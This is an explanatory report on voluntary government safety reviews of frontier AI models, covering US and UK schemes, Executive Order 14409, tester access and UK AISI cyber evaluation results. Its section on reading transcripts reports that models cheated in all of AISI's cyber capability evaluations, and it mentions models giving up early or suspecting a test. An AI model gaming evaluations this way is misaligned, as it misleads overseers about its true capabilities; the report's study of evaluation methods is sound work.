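# Voluntary government safety reviews of frontier AI models and the case for a common benchmark

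## What a voluntary government review of an AI model is, and how the schemes began

In a voluntary government review of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, public officials test the model, usually before its release. The developer can legally refuse the review. Governments seek these reviews for frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability reached so far. In Britain, the reviewer is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In the United States, it has mostly been a small centre in the Commerce Department, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and took a third name in autumn 2026.

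In a typical review, a developer gives officials access to a finished or nearly finished model before launch. The officials test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and look for ways around its built-in protections. They tell the developer what they found, and the developer may fix some of the problems. The developer then decides whether and when to release the model, and the testers cannot veto that decision. According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody at the AI companies or elsewhere in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI's staff.

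The timing matters because a release can be hard to take back. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of a model before its public release, and it is done by developers, outside firms and governments. When developers test their own models, the staff who find a problem answer to managers who want to launch. Many developers also bring in outside firms. Google, for example, told TIME in 2025 that it had shared its Gemini 2.5 Pro model with specialist testers including Apollo Research and Dreadnode. Outside testers and auditors are more independent than employees, but where no law requires an audit, the developer still picks the firm and agrees what it may examine. Governments can draw on settings and staff that private firms usually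 cannot. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agreements that allow for tests in classified settings and for evaluators from across the government.

A general pledge is looser than a review, because a company can promise to test carefully and publish its findings without any official examining the model. A licence is much stricter, since it is illegal for the developer to release the model without one. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that its section on frontier models authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

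### Capability tests, safeguard tests and standards

A capability test measures what a model can do when a competent person is trying to get the most out of it. Testers might give the model a practice network with known weaknesses and see how far in it gets. Safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get a model to do) interfere with this kind of test, because a refusal to write attack code does not show whether the model could write it. For that reason, developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST explained in the same announcement.

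The score also depends on the testers' elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts they use to bring out an ability. It depends too on their harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its memory during the test. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers gave up early.

In a safeguard test, the testers leave the model's protections on and try to defeat them, for instance by disguising a harmful request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. The useful result is how much skill and time the attack took. A model may look alarming on a capability test and reassuring on a safeguard test, and a government has reason to want both because safeguards can fail later while the model's underlying ability remains. In both tests, the testers mostly observe the model's behaviour from outside. *Safety first?*, a study of AI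 evaluation by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, points out that it is very hard to assess whether a model has unforeseen or dangerous capabilities without knowing what is in its training data.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring them. Suppose one model solves 62 of a benchmark's 100 hacking exercises and another solves 58. The scores are comparable only if the testers gave both models the same tools and the same number of tries. A common benchmark also fixes these conditions, so every developer's model is tested on the same tasks under the same procedure and scoring rule.

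But an official cannot tell from a score of 62 out of 100 whether to worry. For that, a government needs a review standard, which sets out which models are reviewed, which tests they take, what score crosses the threshold, how long officials have, and what happens next. Car safety illustrates the difference between a benchmark and a standard fairly well. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, draws a comparison with the American road safety agency, which crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. The crash test is only the benchmark. Most of the standard, meaning what an agency does with the test, was missing for AI models when the schemes began.

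### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The British scheme started in June 2023, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told an audience at London Tech Week that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give UK researchers early access to new models (Morrison, *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*).

A month later the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised security testing "carried out in part by independent experts" and reports on their systems' flaws and risks. The Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023) noted that the text did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The companies also agreed to share information about risks with governments, a weaker commitment than letting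 officials run tests.

Government testing of AI models began in earnest with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023, where ten countries, the European Union and a group of companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed a statement on testing. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called it a landmark agreement to work together on testing new models before release, and said that companies could no longer be the only ones testing their own products. The statement itself, published in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that models developed in their own countries are externally evaluated, both before and after deployment. No company committed to submitting a specific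 model or to meeting a deadline. The governments also said that they would work towards shared testing methods and, in due course, shared standards, so the idea of a common benchmark dates from the start of the reviews.

Haven (2024) reports in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through on the British access promise, while OpenAI had shared models after launch and it was unclear whether it had shared any before. Haven also quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calling pre-deployment testing "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

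At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others had joined by February 2025. The signatories include Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China, as well as American firms. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text in an archive of AI policy documents. Under the commitments, each company should set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and should not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below them. Governments have a mostly advisory role. A company's risk assessment should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by its home government, meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters. The company should also explain how governments take part in assessing its models,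 "if at all".

### Whether the companies kept their word

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored the sixteen companies that had signed by July 2024, using only what each company had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy), the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

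A zero in those figures means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A firm with excellent security would score badly if it published little about it. The study therefore shows how little outsiders could confirm. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the design of the commitments, because nobody had set up a way to monitor them or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out.

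The best-known alleged breach is Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Fortune (2025) judged this a retreat from the July 2023 commitments, which included reports on all major releases more powerful than the state of the art. Google published a six-page card about three weeks later, and on 28 April a 17-page document that mentioned outside testers without naming them. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), Google replied that it was honouring them and that its models undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI". But Google also told TIME that UK AISI had received the model only after its release.

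The parliamentarians' case was stronger on some points than on others. The Seoul text sets no deadline for a model card and does not require companies to give any government a model before launch, let alone a foreign one. It does call for companies to explain what part governments play in their risk assessments, which Google did not do until reporters pressed it. Google's conduct departed furthest from Sunak's account of Bletchley, which described tests before release, but he gave that account in a speech that no company had signed.

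Other companies used the definitions to argue that their commitments did not apply. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025 on the ground that it was "not a frontier model", since other OpenAI models outperformed it. That may well have been correct, but it meant that OpenAI had decided for itself whether its promise applied.

### From pledges to agreements

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced the first American arrangements for actual access to models, in separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum gave the institute a framework for receiving "major new models" before and after their public release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return, working closely with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI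 and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding. The parties did not publish the full text, and Haven observed that the announcement named no consequence for a company that ignored the results.

Still, these agreements led to testing. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. The published total does not show how many took place before launch, so it cannot be used to work out how often companies skipped pre-launch testing.

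The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the American institute became CAISI that June. The American agreements remained in effect after the renaming and the change of administration.

### The events of 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed senior American officials in spring 2026, according to the Financial Times' *Google, xAI and Microsoft agree to US national security reviews*. The company described the model as much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting security flaws. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, similar to those of 2024. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May but dropped it hours beforehand. According to a client note by the lobbying firm BGR, the draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access before a developer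 shared a model with anyone else. On 2 June he signed a reduced version, Executive Order 14409, with a limit of 30 days. Later that month the government intervened directly in releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. The order set a deadline of 1 August for a voluntary review procedure. On 3 August the White House said the procedure, here called the August framework, was complete, but did not publish it. On 29 September leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audit at the White House. The same day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

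Executive Order 14409 added a second American track beside the agreements under which CAISI had been testing individual companies' models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The order focuses on hacking. It creates a category, the covered frontier model, for models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models belong in it. It also provides for trusted partners, organisations that receive a model before its general release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a longer move away from AI safety, in the sense of building human values into models, and towards security against attack. The two tracks overlap, since CAISI has a role in the government's framework for testing models before deployment, according to CNA's *US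 AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report of October 2026.

### Institutes in other countries

Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up similar institutes in 2024 (Canada's is also abbreviated CAISI). India announced one in January 2025 and Australia in November 2025. Britain was working with Singapore on safety testing from the start, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In May 2024 ten countries, including all of those named here except India, joined the European Union in backing the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

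A national institute depends on developers for access to their unreleased models, and the well-documented arrangements are American and British. The United States has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In 2023, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promised Britain early access, which at least Anthropic and Google DeepMind later provided. There is much less public evidence of comparable access for Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, India and Australia, and it would be unsafe to assume that their institutes see frontier models before the public does.

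## Which models are reviewed and what their developers hand over

The legal basis of the American scheme is section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which is public. The working details are in the August framework, which the White House had still not released on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on it. The order and the reported framework differ in places, including on which models they cover.

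### The order, clause by clause

Section 3 gives three officials 60 days to build the scheme: the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War acting through the NSA director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks. They must consult several others, including the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through the director of NIST. CAISI, the NIST centre that already had testing agreements with companies, has no role of its own in section 3.

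Clause (a) requires the officials to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The threshold depends only on cyber capability, so a model that was unusually good at helping someone make a pathogen but mediocre at breaking into computers would not be covered. The officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The wording in the Federal Register leaves some doubt about whether the threshold is also classified, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that it is.

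The NSA director decides which models are over the threshold. The director must first consult the National Cyber Director (who heads the White House office for cybersecurity policy), the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War, but does not need their agreement. The section does not require consulting anyone from Commerce, and it includes no deadline for a decision or way to appeal one. The law firm Ropes & Gray called it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency in the lead rather than a civilian body such as NIST. It also pointed out that developers may not know beforehand whether their models meet classified criteria, and that the public will not get the chance to comment on the criteria that it usually gets when a federal agency sets a standard.

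Clause (b) partly makes up for this by letting developers ask the government, under the voluntary framework, whether a model still under development meets the designation. If a developer never asks, section 3 gives the NSA no way to obtain the model before release. The director could presumably still test and designate the model once it was on sale, since clause (a) is not limited to models that developers bring in. But the designation would have little effect by then, because the rest of the section is about early access.

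Once a model is covered, its developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The order sets no minimum, so access for only a few days would comply. Access is subject to "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but the order does not specify those terms.

The developer can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get the model early. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. In practice, early access would let defenders look for vulnerabilities in their own systems before attackers have the same tool. The section sets no criteria for choosing partners and no rule for resolving disagreements between the developer and officials. Section 2 gives some idea of the candidates, since it requires the Secretary of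 Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Being a partner could be very valuable commercially, and Ropes & Gray warned of a tiered system in which certain companies get the most capable models first.

Clause (c) bars reading any of this as a power to license models. It applies only to section 3, so it takes away no power that the government has under other laws. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June, the month of the order, the government subjected Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to export controls and effectively took them off the market. The order's general provisions also state that it creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. If officials kept a model for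 45 days or let its secrets leak, the developer could not sue under the order and would have to rely on a contract or a statute.

### When the 30 days end

The order counts the 30 days back from the day on which developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", which comes before public release. The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first trusted partner. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), a client alert that Latham & Watkins published the day after the signing, draws attention to this timing. The Congressional Research Service reads the clause in the same way, as do Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, who describe government access, then a narrow release to trusted partners, then wider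 release. Many reports instead describe the 30 days as running up to public release. Forlini, for example, wrote that the order gives AI labs up to 30 days to submit models before their public release.

If a developer plans to give a covered model to its trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April 2027, the two readings produce different schedules.

| Date | As the order is worded | As many reports describe it |
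|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2027 | Government access can begin | Nobody outside the company has the model |
| 1 March 2027 | Government period ends; trusted partners get the model | Trusted partners get the model |
| 2 March 2027 | Trusted partners are using the model | Government access can begin |
| 1 April 2027 | Public release | Government period ends; public release |

Under the order's wording, officials can start checking the model 61 days before its public release, and for the first 30 of those days they are the only outsiders who have it. Under the other reading, banks and utilities would get the model a day before the government, so officials would be checking for dangerous hacking abilities that others could already use. The two start dates differ by the length of the partner stage, which the developer chooses, so a one-week stage would put them only a week apart.

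The wording also does not cover any developer that skips the partner stage and releases straight to the public, since there would be no partner date to count back from. The period would presumably end at the public launch instead. The text also does not specify whether officials keep their access once partners have theirs.

The Information also reported that the draft Trump dropped in May had a 90-day limit. Under that limit, officials in this example could have started on 1 December 2026.

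### What people briefed on the August framework described

White House staff went through the framework with companies on 4 August. The accounts of its contents come from unnamed people who were there or heard about it, and they deserve some caution. Axios later reported, in a scoop on the framework's lack of public incident reporting, that the White House did not let attendees scan or photograph the document, so they were essentially relying on memory.

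Several of these sources told Axios, for its *Scoop* on the framework's contents, that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one whose developer keeps the weights to itself) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They said there was no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports the same from a person familiar with the briefing. The two outlets may have spoken to the same person.

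The reported definition differs from the order's, which has a single test of cyber capability, measured on a benchmark, and makes no distinction between open and closed models. The reported definition adds a condition about how the developer distributes the model, and it refers to national security risks in general, which could include biological weapons as well as hacking. None of the published accounts explain how the two definitions fit together. Perhaps the framework describes roughly which developers should come forward, and the NSA then uses its benchmark to decide which models are covered, but this is a guess.

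During the 30 days, according to Axios' sources, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean that the developer's own staff could not freely use their model while the government had it. That would be a large concession, because companies use unreleased models internally, which earlier proposals for oversight often missed. But "employees" may mean government employees. The order lists insider risk among the terms of the government's access, and restricting which officials can use a model would be an ordinary way to address it.

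Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single office is in charge. Even after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Axios' sources did not know how a company should approach the government or who would have access to its model. In *SCOOP*, Mitchell (2026) reports that some people in the industry said they had received little guidance, while others attributed this to a framework meant to change with the technology.

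The officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Developers keep changing a model until late in its development, so a test of an early version may not describe the released product. But if testers find a serious problem just before launch, the developer has little time to fix it. The order's option to ask about models "under development" would allow earlier contact. The preference for near-final models seems to have changed little in practice, since Nolan describes it as roughly where things already stood in July. Before the meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way.

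### The exclusion of open models

By the same accounts, the framework leaves out open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. But Mitchell reported that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open models later.

On safety grounds alone, the exclusion of open-weight models would be hard to defend. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a review needs to happen before release to be useful. Users can also strip out the safeguards. Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026) reports that Reflection AI, an American company that publishes its models' weights, acknowledged this in a report of 5 November on its model Beam. Reflection tested Beam with help from outside evaluators and rated its added risk as "limited" in all four categories it assessed. That may well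 be right, but it is the company's own rating, and the August framework as described does not call for a government check on it. Reflection was among the companies that the White House briefed on the draft order in May, according to The Information, so the exclusion was not due to a lack of contact with open-weight developers.

One defence is that a voluntary scheme could never have reached the open models that worry Washington most, which are Chinese. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), referring to models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Officials have considered other measures for those models. One is to put Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively bar Americans from using their models without a licence.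 Another is to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches.

Hoefer's argument is persuasive about China, but it does not explain why the framework also omits American open models. Nvidia and Reflection could submit a model to the government as easily as OpenAI can. The reasons for exempting them are probably commercial. TechCentral.ie thought the exemption was likely meant to help the United States compete with China, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thought the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies. But some of the people Nolan heard from feared customers would drift towards closed models that looked "government-approved", which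 would hurt the companies the exemption was supposed to spare.

How much the reviews miss depends on how far open models trail closed ones. If the lag were a year, officials would usually have seen the same abilities in a closed model long before they appeared in an open one, and defenders would have had time to prepare. A lag of a few weeks would leave them little time to do so. Nolan describes the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot as "uncomfortably close" to the American frontier.

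### Compute, measured capability and the developer's own judgement

Most laws on frontier models use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to determine which models they cover. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, according to Latham & Watkins. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same figure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations.

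The attraction of compute is that a developer can work it out before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is over the European line and under the American ones. Nobody has to run a test or argue about what counts as dangerous.

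Compute is only loosely related to what a model can do. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and get much of the larger model's ability for far fewer operations. A developer can also specialise a model. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and a cyber model is worth reviewing for its skill in that one area, however much compute its training used. A compute threshold can miss small or specialised models like these, and it also catches large models with no unusual talent for hacking. A fixed threshold will catch more of those large models as the industry's training runs grow.

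Some proposals also consider a developer's finances. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework, published by Anthropic in June, that would cover developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. This would exempt start-ups, but it would also miss a small company that produced a dangerous model cheaply.

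The order selects models by measured hacking ability, which is what worries officials, so a distilled model that hacks well would cross the threshold while a huge one that hacks badly would not. But a hacking benchmark does not detect other dangers, and it can miss hacking ability that the testers failed to bring out. Nobody knows whether a model qualifies for review until someone has tested it, and a developer that does not know the threshold cannot easily plan a launch around it.

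Coverage also depends on whether the threshold is fixed or rises as models improve. A fixed threshold covers more models as the industry advances, until officials are reviewing models that are no longer remarkable. The phrase "state-of-the-art" in the reported framework suggests a rising threshold, which keeps the workload manageable. But it could exempt a model as dangerous as one officials reviewed six months earlier, just because a better one had since appeared. OpenAI made a similar argument about GPT-4.1 in 2025.

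The remaining option is to let developers decide which of their models qualify for review. One of Axios' sources said this is basically how the framework's definition works, with the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. The developer knows more about its model than anyone else, and knows it earlier. But pressure to launch on time and keep up with competitors could bias its decision, and two companies with equally capable models can honestly reach different answers.

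These approaches can also be combined. A government could use compute as an easy first screen, asking every developer above 10²⁵ operations to come forward, and then use a capability benchmark to decide which models need a full review. The order includes a benchmark but no compute screen. Although it appears to select models by capability alone, the NSA can measure an unreleased model only if its developer brings it in, so developers decide which models are considered.

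### How much the testers get to see

A developer that agrees to a review must decide how much access to give testers. The most limited access is through the ordinary interface, where testers send requests and read the answers as a paying customer would. This is enough to test the model's safeguards, but testing its capabilities requires removing those safeguards.

NIST wrote that developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, so some reviews may have used versions with full safeguards. Nolan reported that UK AISI also switched off key cyber-safety classifiers, the programs that detect and block harmful use, in its July 2026 cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If one company supplies a version with reduced safeguards and another does not, their scores are not comparable, because refusals may lower the second company's score.

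Testers can also ask how the safeguards work. The UK's AI Security Institute says Anthropic and OpenAI both gave it "non-public tooling and safeguard details" for its work with CAISI on finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Someone who knows how a filter is built can go straight to its likely weak points, which matters a lot when time is short. This makes the test harsher than an attack by a stranger, though a determined attacker might eventually learn the same things. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated if they are to help developers find jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

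Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but companies often hide it from customers or show only a summary. Testers who can read the full reasoning can sometimes tell whether a model failed a task because it could not solve it, or because it gave up early or suspected a test. They cannot rely on it completely, because it may omit some of what led to the answer. NIST's announcement of the CAISI agreements does not mention visible reasoning.

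The deepest access is to the weights themselves. A government with a copy could retrain the model to remove its refusals, study its internal workings and run tests without the developer watching. The copy would also be extremely valuable to a thief. Latham & Watkins expected limits on government access to weights to be a material consideration for many developers deciding whether to take part. NIST's announcement does not mention weights. It does provide for testing in classified environments, which might involve moving a copy of the model into a government facility or connecting securely to the company's servers. Axios' sources spoke of models being stored in high-security environments under the August framework, which sounds more like a copy, but the facility could belong to the developer.

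The clearest figure available for the length of a review is the order's maximum of 30 days. NIST gives no period for CAISI's reviews. UK AISI receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, which gives no period either. The Congressional Research Service warned that reviews might be too short to identify the risks. Testers can try fewer approaches in a short review, so finding no problems in three days is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in 30.

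Developers also care who sees their secrets after a review. Evaluators from other agencies may join CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. What a company shows CAISI can therefore reach people outside the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies joining the new framework may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and test results, and that collecting these details in federal systems could attract attackers. The terms can also change, as they did when CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements with companies to reflect directives from the Secretary of Commerce and the administration's AI Action Plan.

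UK AISI also faces the problem that most of the leading developers it deals with are American. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Politico broke the story, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

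The request resembles the sequence in section 3. If UK AISI counted as a trusted partner, American officials would have up to 30 days with a covered model before British officials saw it. In August, Axios' sources could not say whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner.

The dispute did not last long. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* described this as a reversal by Washington. By then the institute was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan said he was very confident about access to the current generation of models, but when asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

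## What the government testers do and what they have found

Of the government testers, UK AISI has the broadest remit. According to its November 2024 report, *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, it tests for cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, the abilities of autonomous agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), weak safeguards and effects on society. AISI said in October 2024 that it had mostly chosen models that seemed likely to match or beat the best existing ones. CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The NSA's classified benchmark covers only hacking. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests in the August framework as cybersecurity assessments too.

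CAISI draws on specialists from elsewhere in the government through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. This arrangement makes sense because a small standards office would struggle to judge alone whether a model's advice on growing a virus was sound. The article describes TRAINS as a new group that will evaluate the models itself. NIST describes a smaller role, in which CAISI convenes the group and evaluators from other agencies give feedback through it.

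### From building tasks to reading transcripts

UK AISI published much of the design of its April 2026 review of Claude Mythos Preview along with the scores. The simplest tasks in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". These are easy to score because the model either produces the flag or does not. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute has 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions by taking it apart).

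A real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for the model to attack. The Last Ones, the range that Mythos Preview eventually completed, imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Estimates like this are partly guesswork. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its narrow tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

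Next, the testers try to draw out the model's full capabilities, a step called elicitation. UK AISI normally switches off the developer's cyber classifiers for these tests and sets a token budget, which limits how long the model can work. In April it allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt at the harder capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million per attempt at the range. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the upper limit, so a larger budget would probably have produced a higher score.

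To track progress over the years, the institute uses a much tighter setup, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple harness. This deliberately understates what the models can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a trend.

Mythos Preview completed the range The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps is useful because it lets the testers compare models that never finish, and because ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely.

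Testers also read the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did, because a score can mislead. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. But the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. A success can also mislead if the model cheated, and in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. There is too much text for people to read all of it closely, so the institute has built tools to search transcripts and help staff decide which parts to examine.

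The testers then report to the developer, which may fix something and let them test again. A second test can be useful even if nothing has been fixed. By May, UK AISI had received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version from later in the model's development. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Both checkpoints were called Mythos Preview, so a government that tested only the first would have underestimated the model.

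There is little sign that the April review changed the model or its release. Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview with 50 organisations, according to the DeepLearning.AI article, and the White House opposed the company's plan to add another 70, citing national security and a possible shortage of computing power. Nothing public connects that objection to the British tests. UK AISI addressed its recommendations to organisations that might be attacked, advising them to install security updates, control access and keep comprehensive logs.

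### Cyber results since April 2026

UK AISI has had to keep replacing its cyber tests because models have become too capable for them. Its main measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete with a given reliability. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute thought this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

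The institute could not tell whether those two models marked a new trend, partly because it was running out of hard tasks. Only six of its narrow tasks would take a human eight hours or more, and the newest Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5 million token cap. The ranges remained difficult for models a little longer than the narrow tasks did.

| Model | Range | Attempts completed | Published |
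|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | Cooling Tower | None | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
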